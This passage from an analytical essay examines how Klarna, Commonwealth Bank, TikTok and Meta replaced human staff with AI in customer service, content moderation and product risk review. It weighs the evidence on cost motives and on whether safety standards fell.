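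Klarna's employee totals are a poor guide to its customer service because they never included the agents, who worked for suppliers. The company shrank from 5,527 full-time employees at the end of 2022 to 3,422 at the end of 2024, according to Banking Dive, and credited AI in its prospectus. Fortune reported in February 2026 that Siemiatkowski expected the workforce to fall from 3,000 to fewer than 2,000 by 2030 without layoffs, because about a fifth of employees leave each year.

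Klarna has begun recruiting its own customers as part-time agents. Siemiatkowski told a podcast in early 2026 that satisfaction with them was "through the roof," according to CX Dive, whose report includes no figure. He wants AI to provide cheap service for everyone and human contact to become a "VIP experience" open to anyone who asks. He also still wants to rely less on outsourced agents.

On balance, Klarna adjusted its use of AI after finding a weakness. It kept the assistant, gave it harder questions and tried to improve the human service behind it, which is roughly what one would hope for. Still, Siemiatkowski had good reason to present the launch as a success, so his admission that cost dominated the decisions is better evidence of the labor-cost motive than the usual accusation from a critic.

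### The 45 jobs at Commonwealth Bank

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank announced it would cut 45 roles in Customer Service Direct, a team that takes customers' calls. It had introduced an AI "voice bot" on its phone lines and said this had reduced the number of calls. According to the union, the bank put the reduction at 2,000 a week.

Even if that figure was right, it doesn't obviously amount to 45 jobs. For a team of 45, 2,000 calls a week is about nine per person each working day. If an average call takes ten minutes, the bot was saving 333 hours a week, enough for about nine people working 38 hours each. If calls average half an hour, it was saving the work of about 26 people. The team may have had long calls or other duties, but the bank would have needed to explain why the drop in calls justified cutting 45 jobs.

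Staff told the Finance Sector Union that calls were in fact increasing. The bank was offering overtime and had asked team leaders to answer phones. The union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* calls the bank's claim "an outright lie" and says the bank repeatedly refused to be open about call volumes. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

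In August, with another hearing due on the 25th, the bank reversed its decision to cut 45 jobs. According to the union, managers admitted that they had not properly considered that the increase in calls would continue for months. The bank was vaguer, telling Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine, that its first assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the roles were not redundant. It apologized to the staff and let them choose between keeping their jobs, moving elsewhere in the bank and leaving with a payout.

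The union had an interest in making the bank look dishonest, and the bank may have believed what it said. The bot could have handled 2,000 calls a week while demand for help grew by more than that. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a team can answer 20,000 calls a week and receives 19,000. A bot handles 2,000 of these, so the bank cuts the team's capacity to 18,000. Then demand grows by 10 percent, or 1,900 calls. The team now receives 18,900 calls and can't answer 900 of them, even though the bot works as promised.

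To avoid this mistake, the bank needed to know how many calls its staff would still receive, which measuring the bot's performance would not have shown. It could have found out by keeping everyone for a few more months and watching the queue. The 45 roles were less than 2 percent of its 2,400 contact center staff, so waiting would have cost little. The bank was also already paying overtime on its phone lines, which should have made it slow to declare the people who answered them surplus.

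The bank's statement that it "should have been more thorough" therefore seems fair. It is harder to say whether the wish to save on wages made it careless, because a bad forecast can also come from managers who trusted a new tool too much or never spoke to the team leaders on the phones. Still, the bank announced the cuts before it had good evidence that it could do without the staff, as one would expect if the savings had determined the timing.

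By its chief executive's account, Klarna misjudged the quality of its service. Commonwealth Bank misjudged how many people it needed, which is much easier to notice. Anyone working on the bank's phones could see that the calls kept coming, and a union could use what they saw to start a legal dispute within weeks. Poor answers at Klarna would have been scattered across millions of private chats. The human agents who dealt with the aftermath worked for suppliers, and probably had less chance to challenge Klarna's decisions than the bank's employees had to challenge their employer's.

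### Cheap mistakes and a lower bar

When the AI makes a mistake at either company, the customer is usually left confused or loses time or a modest amount of money, as in the Air Canada case. The company can refund a fee or correct an account, and most customers will then be no worse off, so such mistakes don't justify years of trials.

Klarna's figures allow a rough estimate of how many mistakes would be too many. Savings of $3.3 million a month, spread over 2.3 million conversations, come to about $1.45 per conversation. If the average mistake costs the customer and Klarna $50 between them, the assistant could make almost 3 more mistakes per 100 conversations than human agents before the harm outweighed the savings. At $5,000 a mistake, the limit would be about 3 more per 10,000 conversations. The calculation leaves out the time customers save by getting an answer in 2 minutes, which would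 allow for somewhat more mistakes.

A low safety bar can also be the quickest way to learn. Gans's argument for launching early when the deployer can reverse the rollout fits Klarna well. Klarna still had more than 2,000 human agents after the launch, and it could buy more help from suppliers that employed about 200,000 people. Commonwealth Bank could also reverse its decision quickly, because the 45 staff were still available. But they had spent weeks worrying about their jobs, and some had worked at the bank for decades.

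But a decision that the company can reverse may still leave the customer with a loss. Someone has to notice the mistake, and the customer often has the best chance of doing so. Klarna's assistant tells people how to pay and how to extend a due date, and Klarna charges reminder fees when they pay late. According to Fintech Takes, fees from consumers, mostly reminder fees, made up 16 percent of Klarna's transaction and service revenue in 2024, up from 12 percent in 2022. This isn't evidence that the assistant causes late payments, but a wrong due date could bring Klarna money instead of costing it any. Klarna therefore can't wait for its own losses to reveal the fault and has to check samples of the assistant's answers.

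The customer also needs to reach someone who can fix the problem, so staffing is part of the safety bar even for a simple chatbot. If a bank's bot gives a caller the wrong information and a person corrects it five minutes later, it does hardly any harm. But if the bank has cut too many phone staff, the caller may wait an hour or give up, and the mistake can become expensive. Commonwealth Bank's error about capacity could therefore have made its bot's mistakes more harmful, even if the bot made them no more often.

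Some customer service calls are urgent. Customers contact Klarna about purchases they never authorized, and banks hear from people whose cards thieves are still using. A payment taken in error can leave someone without money for rent, and a refund the following week won't undo the missed rent payment. AI should meet a higher safety bar for these inquiries than for a question about a refund, even though both arrive through the same phone line or chat window.

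Companies have long sorted customers in other ways. A software engineer told Orosz that Citibank automated 95 percent of its phone support requests from about 2008 and closed a call center of 7,000 people in Mexico. The bank realized that the system annoyed people, so it connected its most valuable customers directly to a human and left the rest with the automated system. That protects the bank's revenue, but an emptied account may hurt a customer with a small balance more than a rich customer. If the bank sorted callers by what they could lose, anyone reporting a theft would go straight to a person, and the assistant would handle tasks like confirming that a payment has arrived.

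## TikTok's cuts to human content moderators

A mistake in content moderation, the work of finding and removing posts that break a platform's rules, can affect thousands of viewers, while a wrong answer from Klarna's assistant misleads only the customer who asked. In August 2025 TikTok announced plans to cut more than 400 jobs in the London teams that did this work and to rely more on AI. TikTok says the change makes users safer. When a parliamentary committee asked for the evidence, TikTok described its conclusions but didn't share the data behind them.

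### How software and people divide the work

Platforms sort posts with classifiers, programs that estimate how likely a post is to break a rule. TikTok's AI reviews every upload and passes possible violations to people, according to the company's letter to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Follow-ups from 25 February oral evidence session* (2025). Ali Law, TikTok's director of public policy for northern Europe, told the committee at a hearing in March 2026 that a video goes through moderation again if its views pass certain thresholds, and that a person may then look at it (*Follow-up on Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms inquiry*, 2026).

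A moderation system can leave a harmful post up or remove a harmless one. The first error might expose a child to a video that encourages self-harm. The second might remove a reporter's lawful footage of a war or a small shop's best advertisement. Most of the harm from either error falls on people outside the company, although TikTok can lose advertisers and now faces fines.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that users upload a million videos, 5,000 of them harmful, and a classifier gives each a score from 0 to 1. It scores 3,500 harmful videos and 500 harmless ones above 0.9, and another 1,000 harmful and 4,500 harmless ones between 0.7 and 0.9. Human reviewers judge 90 percent of the videos between 0.7 and 0.9 correctly.

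| Rule | Harmful videos left up | Harmless videos removed |
|---|---|---|
| Software removes everything above 0.9 | 1,500 | 500 |
| Software removes everything above 0.7 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Software removes everything above 0.9, and people judge those between 0.7 and 0.9 | 600 | 950 |

At 30 seconds per video, the reviewers would need about 46 hours. A company that wants to save those hours has to accept the results in one of the first two rows or find a better classifier.

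### When Facebook and YouTube sent their moderators home

In March 2020, Facebook and YouTube sent most of their moderators home because of the pandemic and let software make more of the decisions. Facebook kept paying its moderators, so the episode gives some idea of what happens when software replaces human moderators for reasons other than saving on labor.

YouTube chose to remove too much rather than too little, as in the second row of the table. Its transparency reports show 6.1 million videos removed in the first quarter of 2020 and 11.4 million in the second. Appeals roughly doubled, from about 166,000 to 325,000, and the share that succeeded rose from about a quarter to about half, with YouTube restoring about 161,000 videos, up from 41,000. YouTube had expected this and warned users in advance, mostly withheld the penalties that normally follow a removal, and assigned more staff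 to appeals.

Facebook removed 22.5 million hate speech posts, up from 9.6 million, and credited the increase partly to better detection in several languages. But it acted on only about 0.9 million posts about suicide and self-injury, down from 1.7 million. On Instagram, which Facebook owns, the same count fell from about 1.3 million to 275,000. Facebook blamed the shortage of reviewers for these drops, though people may also have posted different things during lockdown. Facebook couldn't always offer appeals, so the low number of appeals that quarter doesn't show that its decisions were accurate.

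For some categories of harmful content, Facebook could no longer estimate how much remained on the platform, because people have to review samples to make that estimate. A company that saves on reviewers can lose the ability to tell that its moderation has become worse.

Facebook and YouTube both brought human moderators back. YouTube told the Financial Times in September 2020 that it was returning more decisions to them, and its removals fell to about 7.9 million in the third quarter. Instagram's count for suicide and self-injury returned to about 1.3 million as reviewers resumed work. The companies could make this change quickly because they had kept their human moderators as a fallback.

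Moderation models have improved a great deal since 2020. The classifiers used then mostly learned to recognize one type of violation from labeled examples, while newer language models can apply a written rule and take context into account. In Sky News' *TikTok boss insists teens' safety not at risk from AI moderation*, Law gives the example of a knife, which newer models can recognize as harmless in a cooking video and threatening in a violent one. He also told MPs that human moderators now see 76 percent less of the most graphic material, which benefits people whose job can traumatize them. The 2020 results are therefore a poor guide to how accurate TikTok's software is today. They are still a good reason to test each type of harm separately, since Facebook's hate speech figures alone would have made its automation look successful.

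### The cuts in London and elsewhere

TikTok had been reducing its moderation teams for some time. In October 2024 it told at least 125 of its roughly 500 UK safety staff that they might lose their jobs, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *TikTok plans mass job cuts on UK moderation and safety teams* (2024). The same month, about 500 employees in Malaysia, most of them moderators, learned that they were losing their jobs. *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) reports that TikTok cut 300 jobs in the Netherlands and 150 in Germany in the weeks before the London announcement of August 22, 2025. The German cuts included the moderation team in Berlin.

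The London cuts also affected people who did not moderate videos. Quinn reports in *Campaigners Demand TikTok “Comes Clean” Over AI Job Cuts* that about a third of the roles were in a team that labels data for AI. Law said that technical progress had made some of the labeling unnecessary. Interviews in Data Workers' Inquiry's *Unveiling The Invisible Lives of TikTok Data Workers in London* (2026) show that before the cuts, London also had quality analysts, as well as staff who dealt directly with users at risk of suicide. Using software to remove a video of self-harm does not replace the work of trying to get help to the person who filmed it.

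TikTok planned to move some of the work to other European offices and outside contractors instead of to AI, SpaceDaily reported. TikTok's contractors often operate where wages are far lower, and offshoring is another way to save on labor. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found that some moderators working for a contractor in Colombia earned as little as £235 a month in 2022, when moderators in the UK earned about £2,000. Better classifiers could explain why TikTok needs fewer moderators, but they don't explain why it would replace some of those in London with moderators elsewhere.

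TikTok says the changes were "solely designed" to make moderation faster and more effective. Neowin's *TikTok letting go of hundreds of UK moderators for AI systems* quotes the company's explanation that concentrating the work in fewer places would help. TikTok's overall spending gives this some support. It expected to spend $2 billion on safety in 2024 and says it spent the same in 2025, so it may have shifted money from wages to software and contractors instead of keeping it. At £26,000 a year, which the union gave as the lowest pay in the London teams, 400 people would cost £10.4 million, less than 1 percent of the safety budget. TikTok could have kept them for several more months at little cost, although the same delay in every country would have cost much more.

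The moderators believe TikTok made the cuts to stop them from organizing. TikTok announced the cuts eight days before the moderators were due to vote on union recognition, according to TUC's *Unions and online safety campaigners call on MPs to stop TikTok*, a letter from unions and safety campaigners. In June, TikTok had promised hundreds of new UK jobs. *TikTok faces legal action over moderator cuts* (Carroll, 2025) describes internal documents in which TikTok planned to keep its London moderators at least until the end of 2025, because their work was growing in volume and complexity. TikTok finished the cuts at about that date, so the timing fits the plan, but growing and more complex work is a reason to keep moderators.

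TikTok calls the accusation baseless and describes the cuts as part of a global reorganization. Its earlier cuts in other countries support that description, since the London union vote can't explain them. Both explanations could be true if the reorganization was already under way and the vote affected when TikTok made the London cuts.

TechRepublic's *TikTok Faces Legal Action in UK as Dismissed Staff Allege ‘Union Busting’* (2026) reports that former moderators have taken the dispute to an employment tribunal. Four members of another London team brought a second case, according to *UK TikTok hit with second union-busting lawsuit in two months*, a press release from Foxglove, a legal nonprofit that supports the workers. Sky News reported in February 2026 that 11 of the 24 people at risk in that team lost their jobs and that, according to the lawsuit, all 11 had openly taken part in union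 activity. Because these cases concern the workers' rights, even a ruling in their favor may reveal little about whether TikTok's moderation became worse.

### What MPs asked and what TikTok answered

The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee questioned TikTok in February 2025, when Law stressed the "nuance, skills and training" that human moderators bring to hateful and misleading content. Eight months later the committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, wrote that the job cuts seemed to contradict what TikTok had told the committee. She asked how many jobs would go, how those workers supported moderation, and whether TikTok had assessed the risk to users. She also asked whether outside contractors would take over the work, The Independent reported. TikTok had until November 10 to reply.

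Law replied on November 7 that the evidence suggested the changes "would speed up and improve the efficacy of moderation," and that company analysis pointed to a positive effect on user safety. But TikTok shared neither the data nor a risk assessment, according to Nation.Cymru's *TikTok fails to ease MPs’ concerns over AI moderation* (2025). Onwurah said TikTok had "come up empty." TikTok said this did not reflect the facts and pointed to the removal statistics it publishes every quarter.

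At the hearing in March 2026, Law said that TikTok tests whether a proposed change improves outcomes before making it, measuring speed and efficacy, and that it had given some of the data to Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator. TikTok may therefore have carried out a good pre-deployment evaluation and kept it from MPs. A summary of error rates by type of harm, before and after the change, would have given the committee something to check. Companies have reason to keep finer details secret, since people who post banned material could use them to avoid detection, but such a summary would reveal very little.

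TikTok's stated safety bar is sensible. Law told Sky News that new technology has to match or exceed the existing process, and that TikTok introduces it gradually, with human oversight, to correct problems. If TikTok applied that standard to every type of harm and every language, few people could reasonably object to the software. Outsiders can't tell how TikTok measured "efficacy," or whether it had the results before it chose the date for the cuts.

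The committee also suspected that TikTok had already decided to make the cuts. In November TikTok still called them proposals. Law maintained in March that this was accurate because the consultation had not finished, although some staff had already signed settlements. The MP Daniel Zeichner found the distinction "a bit semantic." UK employment law requires a genuine consultation, so Law's wording may have been correct, but the signed settlements would have made it harder for TikTok to act on a bad test result.

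On the day of the hearing, a police report described offenders using TikTok's virtual gifts to reward children for performing certain acts on livestreams. Zeichner asked how the new system had missed this when a human would have spotted it instantly. Law replied that only automation can cope with 100 million uploads a day. The point about volume is reasonable, but context matters most in cases like a livestream where a child responds to gifts from strangers. Nobody has shown that the London moderators would have caught these livestreams.

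### What the removal figures leave out

TikTok says it finds over 99 percent of the violating content it removes before anyone reports it. The percentage covers only what TikTok removed. For example, a system that removed 900 of 1,000 harmful videos, 9 of them after user reports, would score 99 percent. A system that removed only 600 of the same videos, 3 of them after user reports, would score 99.5 percent, although it would leave up 400 harmful videos instead of 100.

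The share of removals made by software has a similar weakness, because it rises when people remove fewer videos. TikTok put the share at 80 percent in October 2024 and 86 percent a year later. By the second quarter of 2026 it was more than 97 percent, according to *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026). If software removes 860 harmful videos and people remove 140, the automated share is 86 percent. If the company then dismisses most of the people, and the rest remove only 27 while software still removes 860, the share rises to 97 percent and 113 more harmful videos stay up.

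TikTok's total removals, by contrast, rose from 175 million videos in the last quarter of 2025 to more than 188 million in the second quarter of 2026. But a spam video counts the same in this total as a video that encourages suicide, so the total can rise even while TikTok misses more of the most serious violations.

Onwurah had asked whether there was more misinformation on TikTok than a year earlier. In its answer of April 2026, TikTok (2026) gave her these figures:

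| | Last quarter of 2024 | Last quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 153 million | 175 million |
| Violating videos as a share of all published | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Videos removed for misinformation | 1.3 million | 2.8 million |
| Removed before a report | 98.8% | 99.2% |
| Removed before anyone viewed them | 80.1% | 93% |

Removals for misinformation more than doubled, which could mean that there was more of it or that TikTok got better at finding it. The letter acknowledges that removal figures change for many reasons. At the hearing, a Meta representative had also answered a question about misinformation by describing how much better the company had become at finding it, and Onwurah replied that the question was how much was actually on the platform.

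The share of violating videos probably counts only the violations TikTok found, so it doesn't seem to answer her question. If it does count only those, the figures imply that users published about 22 billion videos in the last quarter of 2024 and 35 billion a year later. At the old rate, TikTok would have removed about 245 million videos in the later quarter, 70 million more than it did. These estimates are very rough because the figures are rounded. Harmful videos may have become less common, or TikTok may have missed more of them, and the figures fit both explanations equally well. The figures are also hard to reconcile with Law's 100 million uploads a day, which would mean TikTok removed almost 2 percent of uploads. His number may have been out of date or covered only part of the platform.

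The figure for videos removed before anyone saw them is more useful because early removal prevents harm, and the improvement is large. But the remaining 7 percent is still about 12 million videos in three months, and the figure excludes harmful videos that TikTok never found.

TikTok's measure of wrongful removals is also incomplete, because it counts a harmless video as correctly removed if the user never appeals. TikTok (2026) reported in a separate statement that it had reinstated fewer than 5 percent of the videos it removed in the last quarter of 2025. Five percent of the 175 million removed videos would be nearly 9 million.

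YouTube has used a better method since 2021. People review a random sample of viewed videos, and YouTube publishes an estimate of the share of views that went to videos breaking its rules. For the last quarter of 2020, the estimate was 16 to 18 views per 10,000. This includes violations that YouTube's classifiers missed. If TikTok had published similar estimates, by type of harm, for the months before and after the London cuts, the argument with the committee could have been much shorter.

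### Ofcom and the further cuts of 2026

Ofcom enforces the Online Safety Act, which since July 2025 has required platforms to use "proportionate systems and processes" to protect children from harmful content. Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told the UK Parliament that the test is whether companies have such systems and moderate their content adequately. A platform that dismisses moderators can still pass that test if its software moderates as well as they did. This seems right in principle, because a rule that required platforms to keep a fixed number of moderators could preserve worse moderation.

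Ofcom also surveys children about what they have seen, which removal counts can't measure. In a four-week period, 73 percent of those aged 11 to 17 encountered harmful content online. CARE's *Ofcom increases scrutiny on YouTube and TikTok over child safety* (2026) reports that 53 percent of secondary school children came across it on TikTok, compared with 36 percent on YouTube and 34 percent on Instagram. TikTok's higher figure may partly reflect how much time children spend there, and some of what upset them may not break any rule.

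The survey does not show that the London cuts made things worse. According to Reed Smith's *UK Online Safety Act 2023*, Ofcom found no significant change in children's exposure in the nine months after the new duties began. TikTok completed the cuts during those months. A sharp decline in its moderation might have changed Ofcom's figure, but a small one could easily go undetected because the figure covers many platforms. In the OECD's incident monitor, *TikTok Lays Off Moderators, Increases Reliance on AI for Content Moderation* (2025) recorded concerns about the cuts but no reported harm when they were announced, before most of the staff had left.

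On July 16, 2026, Ofcom opened an investigation into whether TikTok was failing in its duties to children. Ofcom's *Investigation into TikTok’s compliance with duties to protect children* (2026) cites children's exposure to harmful content and doubts about how well TikTok identifies underage users. It does not mention moderator numbers, and opening an investigation is not a finding against the company. Channels Television's *UK Opens Probe Into TikTok’s Child Safety Measures* (2026) reported that TikTok said it was "confident" it met its obligations. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, so a fine could cost TikTok far more than the London wages.

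Slaughter and May's *Protecting children online* reports that Ofcom is also exploring the use of new inspection powers. These powers could matter more than the fine because Ofcom would not have to rely on the platforms' own accounts of how their systems perform.

TikTok has continued to cut safety jobs. Two weeks before the investigation opened, it announced plans to cut 667 jobs in Ireland, 40 percent of its staff there. Israel reports that most were in the department responsible for safety in Europe, the Middle East and Latin America. According to a union's open letter, the people at risk included those who write the rules and specialists in child abuse, violent extremism and self-harm. The Irish Times' *TikTok starts offering redundancy agreements to staff in Dublin* (2026) puts the net loss at about 300 jobs, because TikTok also planned to create 320 new ones.

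This time TikTok did not attribute the cuts to AI. It told The Straits Times that it was centralizing parts of its workforce to keep its teams "scalable and agile" (*TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year*, 2026). By mid-September it was planning another round of layoffs in Dublin, The Irish Times reported (*Fresh fears for Dublin jobs as TikTok plans lay-offs*, 2026).

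## Meta's automation of its own product risk reviews

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, has automated much of the risk review it does before releasing a product. TikTok's software, by contrast, replaced people who checked what users had already posted. A company can save wages by automating pre-deployment evaluation even when the product under review replaces no workers. A fault in the reviewing software can also do more damage than a fault in a single chatbot, because it lowers the safety bar for every product the software reviews.

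### What the reviews were and who could stop a launch

Meta's privacy and integrity reviews assessed whether a new feature could violate users' privacy, harm minors or spread misleading or toxic content. Allyn and Bond's NPR report *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (2025), based on internal documents, found that people had done almost all of this work until recently. Risk assessors had to approve an update before it could go out to billions of users.

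Meta was legally required to conduct privacy reviews. In 2018, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began investigating whether Facebook, as Meta was then called, had violated a 2012 order about users' data. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and overhaul its approach to privacy, and a court approved the settlement in April 2020, according to *Final FTC Agreement Represents a New Level of Accountability for Privacy* (Protti, 2020). Michel Protti was the company's chief privacy officer for product and later ran the automation of its risk reviews.

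The order requires Meta to review the privacy risks of every new or modified product, service or practice before introducing it, and to document its decisions. The FTC also required an independent assessor, who may not rely mainly on what managers say. The order concerns users' data, so reviews of other harms, such as misinformation, probably depended more on Meta's own judgment.

In February 2025, The Information's *Meta Curbs Privacy Teams' Sway Over Product Releases* described an internal post that gave privacy teams less authority to delay launches. Product teams would make the final decision on which privacy risks were acceptable and whether to release a product. This change matters as much as the automation, because finding problems doesn't protect users if the product team can launch anyway.

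### The questionnaire and the instant decision

Allyn and Bond reported in May 2025 that Meta planned to automate up to 90 percent of its risk assessments. A product team would fill out a questionnaire about its project and, in most cases, receive an "instant decision" from an AI system. The decision would identify areas of risk and set requirements for dealing with them. Before launching, the team would verify for itself that it had met those requirements.

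People would still review some projects, including those with new risks and those where the product team wanted more feedback. But manual review would no longer be the default, and the product team would decide whether to ask for it.

The system therefore depends heavily on answers from people who want to launch. If a team describes a feature as meant for adults and doesn't mention that teenagers can open it too, the software might make a good decision based on that description but miss the feature's main risk. An experienced reviewer could miss this risk too, but could also ask the team who else will be able to use the feature.

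One former Meta executive told NPR that launching more products with less scrutiny would increase risk. An employee close to the reviews called the plan "fairly irresponsible." That employee may have had a job to protect, but Zvika Krieger, who left as Meta's director of responsible innovation in 2022, shared the concern. He said that most product managers and engineers aren't privacy experts, and that some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks." Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch.

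Meta answered that it was automating only low-risk decisions and auditing the results. In a statement for *Meta wants to replace its human workers with AI* (Burleigh, 2025), the company said technology would add "consistency and predictability" to such decisions, while people would handle novel or complex issues. But the internal documents show that Meta was also considering automated reviews for AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. Both accounts could be accurate if most changes in those areas are minor, such as new wording on a parental settings page. Safety would then depend on how reliably Meta separates the minor changes from the others.

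Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, wrote in June 2025 that the tool flagged legal and policy requirements and did not make decisions about risk, according to CPO Magazine's *Meta Announces New Layoff of Privacy Compliance Employees*. That is hard to reconcile with an "instant decision," unless the decision is only a list of requirements. In that case, the product team decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, which was Krieger's worry.

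### The job cuts and what followed

On October 22, 2025, Protti told the risk organization that Meta was cutting jobs there because it had replaced many manual reviews with automated ones. He gave no total. The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025), citing the New York Times, puts the number at more than 100, while CPO Magazine's account of the same reporting includes people Meta moved to other jobs. Meta's *Privacy Progress Update*, an undated page on its website, reports that over 3,000 people work primarily on privacy. If that figure was still roughly right, the cuts affected about 3 percent of them, although the share among people who reviewed products was probably much higher.

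The Week also reports that AI would review low-risk updates, which people would audit later, and that people would still review high or novel risks. Moving the human check to after launch makes it much less useful for privacy, because Meta can't take back data that a feature has already exposed, even if it withdraws the feature within hours.

By March 2026 the automated system was at the center of a broader program called Risk Review. *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (Protti, 2026), Meta's public account of the program, reports that the company conducts tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year. AI usually does a first pass, and experts are "double checking for accuracy." This could mean that an expert reads every decision before launch or that experts sample decisions afterward, and the earlier reports suggest the second. Protti claims "dramatically better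 outcomes" but gives no error rate for either the software or the people it replaced, and Meta does not appear to have published one elsewhere.

Meta has published such figures for content moderation. In November 2026, responding to employees who called its automated moderation a mess, Meta said that its newer AI systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than people and found 10 percent more violations. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports both sides in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. Moderation errors are easier to count because a second person can check the same post the next day, while a missed privacy risk may not surface for years. Still, the figures suggest that Meta is willing to publish a comparison when the result is favorable.

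Meanwhile, Meta has more work to review. The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%*, which summarizes a Reuters investigation, reports that changes to Meta's internal platforms and infrastructure rose by 220 percent in a year as AI agents wrote more code, while new or upgraded features that reached users rose by 36 percent. Major technical and security incidents rose by 40 percent, and an internal post in April blamed unchecked AI agents for disruptive actions. These incidents include service outages, which a privacy review would not be expected to prevent, so they are poor evidence about Risk Review. But if AI writes a feature and similar AI reviews it, both may miss the same problems, as Catalini and colleagues warned.

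One failure in 2026 was closer to what a pre-launch review should catch. *Meta AI Bug Exposes Over 20,000 Instagram Accounts* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that an AI tool at Meta allowed unauthorized access to the accounts because it failed to verify email addresses properly during password resets. A reviewer would want to know how a tool that can reset passwords verifies the identity of the person requesting the reset. But no public evidence connects the failure to the automated reviews, and human reviewers might have approved the same tool.

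No regulator appears to have acted publicly on the automation itself. According to the legal commentary site JD Supra, the FTC order requires an outside assessment every two years for 20 years. The first was due within 180 days. The FTC (2020) issued the order in April 2020, so one two-year period ended around October 2026, and the assessment for that period would cover the automation from the start. The settlement that the FTC (2019) filed in court requires Meta to give the Justice Department copies of the assessments, but the public may see much less of them.

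### Wages, speed or consistency

The documents best support speed as the motive. Executives complained that reviews slowed launches, according to The Information. Allyn and Bond report that people inside Meta saw the plan as a win for product developers. They also describe the company's years-long push to use AI to move faster as competition from TikTok, OpenAI and Snap grew.

In the October 2025 memo, Protti gave consistency as the reason, writing that automation had produced "more accurate and reliable compliance outcomes." Meta would naturally prefer this explanation, but it used much the same language with its own staff as in public. It was also widening the reviews at the time. IAPP's *Meta's risk evolution* (2025), a broadcast by an association of privacy professionals, presents the automation as part of a change that extended the reviews to new kinds of risk.

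Saving wages is the weakest explanation for the original plan. If each of 100 employees cost Meta $300,000 a year, which is only a guess, the cuts would save $30 million a year. Meta took in that much revenue every two hours in 2024, when its revenue was $164.5 billion. Launching a profitable feature a few weeks earlier could easily be worth more.

The wish to save on wages explains the job cuts better than it explains the plan to automate reviews. Protti wrote in the memo that "we don't need as many roles in some areas as we once did," so Meta did turn the automation into savings. It could have kept the same people and had them examine the remaining 10 percent of projects more closely, or audit more of the automated decisions. OPB's *Meta will lay off 10% of its staff* (2026) reports that Meta announced the layoffs in April 2026, and that its chief people officer wrote that the aim was to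 run more efficiently and offset other investments. A company with that aim has an obvious reason to cut staff whose work brings in no revenue.

Cheaper evaluation can raise the safety bar, though. In the earlier worked example, a deployer with no wages to save and a testing bill of $50,000 a month tested for 6.0 months and left a 2.5 percent chance of a serious fault. If software did equally good tests for $5,000 a month, the deployer would test for 10.6 months and leave a 0.25 percent chance. But if each month of delay also costs $400,000 in lost sales, the cheaper tests extend testing only from 1.6 months to 1.8, and the chance of a serious fault is still about 20 percent.

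Meta looks more like the second case, because delay costs it far more than reviewers do. An instant review also removes the delay, which is probably its main attraction. Whether the safety bar falls then depends almost entirely on how many problems the instant review misses.

### The case for automating

Human review had weaknesses. Protti writes that experts often spent hours gathering information and filling in standard forms before a review could start. With tens of thousands of reviews a year and hundreds of data protection laws worldwide, reviewers could hardly have given every small change serious thought. Some reviews were probably already nominal, and two reviewers could easily have set different requirements for the same feature. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, told NPR that a company can't have both speed and quality without using more AI, since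 reviewers have only so many hours. She added that people still need to check the systems.

Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* points out that the quoted parts of Protti's memo mention automation but not AI. After years of fast growth, Meta may have organized a messy process so that it needed fewer people. A fixed rule that always requires a deletion date for location data is more reliable than a tired reviewer, and applying it doesn't require a language model.

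Reviewing a plan also can't catch errors in code written afterward. The FTC has alleged that coding errors let children using Messenger Kids, an app for under-13s, join group chats and video calls with contacts their parents hadn't approved. The alleged errors occurred between December 2017 and July 2019, before the 2020 order and long before the automation. Meta replied that the error violated no order and that the company had complied with the order's section on its privacy program.

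Protti says Risk Review uses software to look for such errors while engineers are still writing the code. Meta is also building controls that don't depend on anyone's judgment before launch. *PrivacyLib* (Nagabhairava, Roth and colleagues, 2026) describes privacy controls that Meta applies when its systems access data. If those controls work, a problem that a reviewer misses does less harm.

The case for automation is strongest for privacy reviews, where many requirements are specific enough for software to check, and weaker for integrity reviews. EPIC, a US privacy group, argued in September 2025 that AI cannot accurately assess risks that depend on how people and technology interact. That seems too strong given how quickly the models have improved, but predicting how teenagers will misuse a new feature is certainly harder than checking whether data has a deletion date.

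### How Meta could show that the software catches as much

The audits Meta mentions could be too small to show whether the software misses more serious problems than people would. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software handles 18,000 reviews a year and 1 percent of the projects, or 180, have a serious problem. If people would catch 80 percent of these problems and the software catches 70 percent, the software misses 54 instead of 36. An audit of 500 randomly chosen decisions would include only about five projects with a serious problem. On average, the software would miss one or two of these and people would miss one, so the audit couldn't reliably show a difference.

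To detect a gap of that size reliably, Meta would need to test the software on roughly 300 known problems and human reviewers on a similar number. It should have plenty, because it has years of documented reviews and knows which products later caused trouble. It could run the software on old proposals that the software was not trained on, and give some of them to reviewers who had never seen them. It could also plant faults in realistic new proposals and check whether the software and the reviewers find them.

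Auditors would have to examine the finished product as well as the questionnaire, since a wrong answer on the questionnaire can make a bad decision look correct. They should also count how often a project that needed a human reviewer didn't get one.

Meta could also use Europe as a comparison. According to an internal announcement that NPR saw, Meta's headquarters in Ireland would keep making decisions about products and user data in the European Union. If staff there still review features that the software has approved for other countries, Meta can count the serious problems they find that the software missed. It would have to allow for stricter European law, since some of the extra requirements would reflect different rules rather than a better review.

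## Breast cancer screening: a labor-saving system tested in a randomized trial

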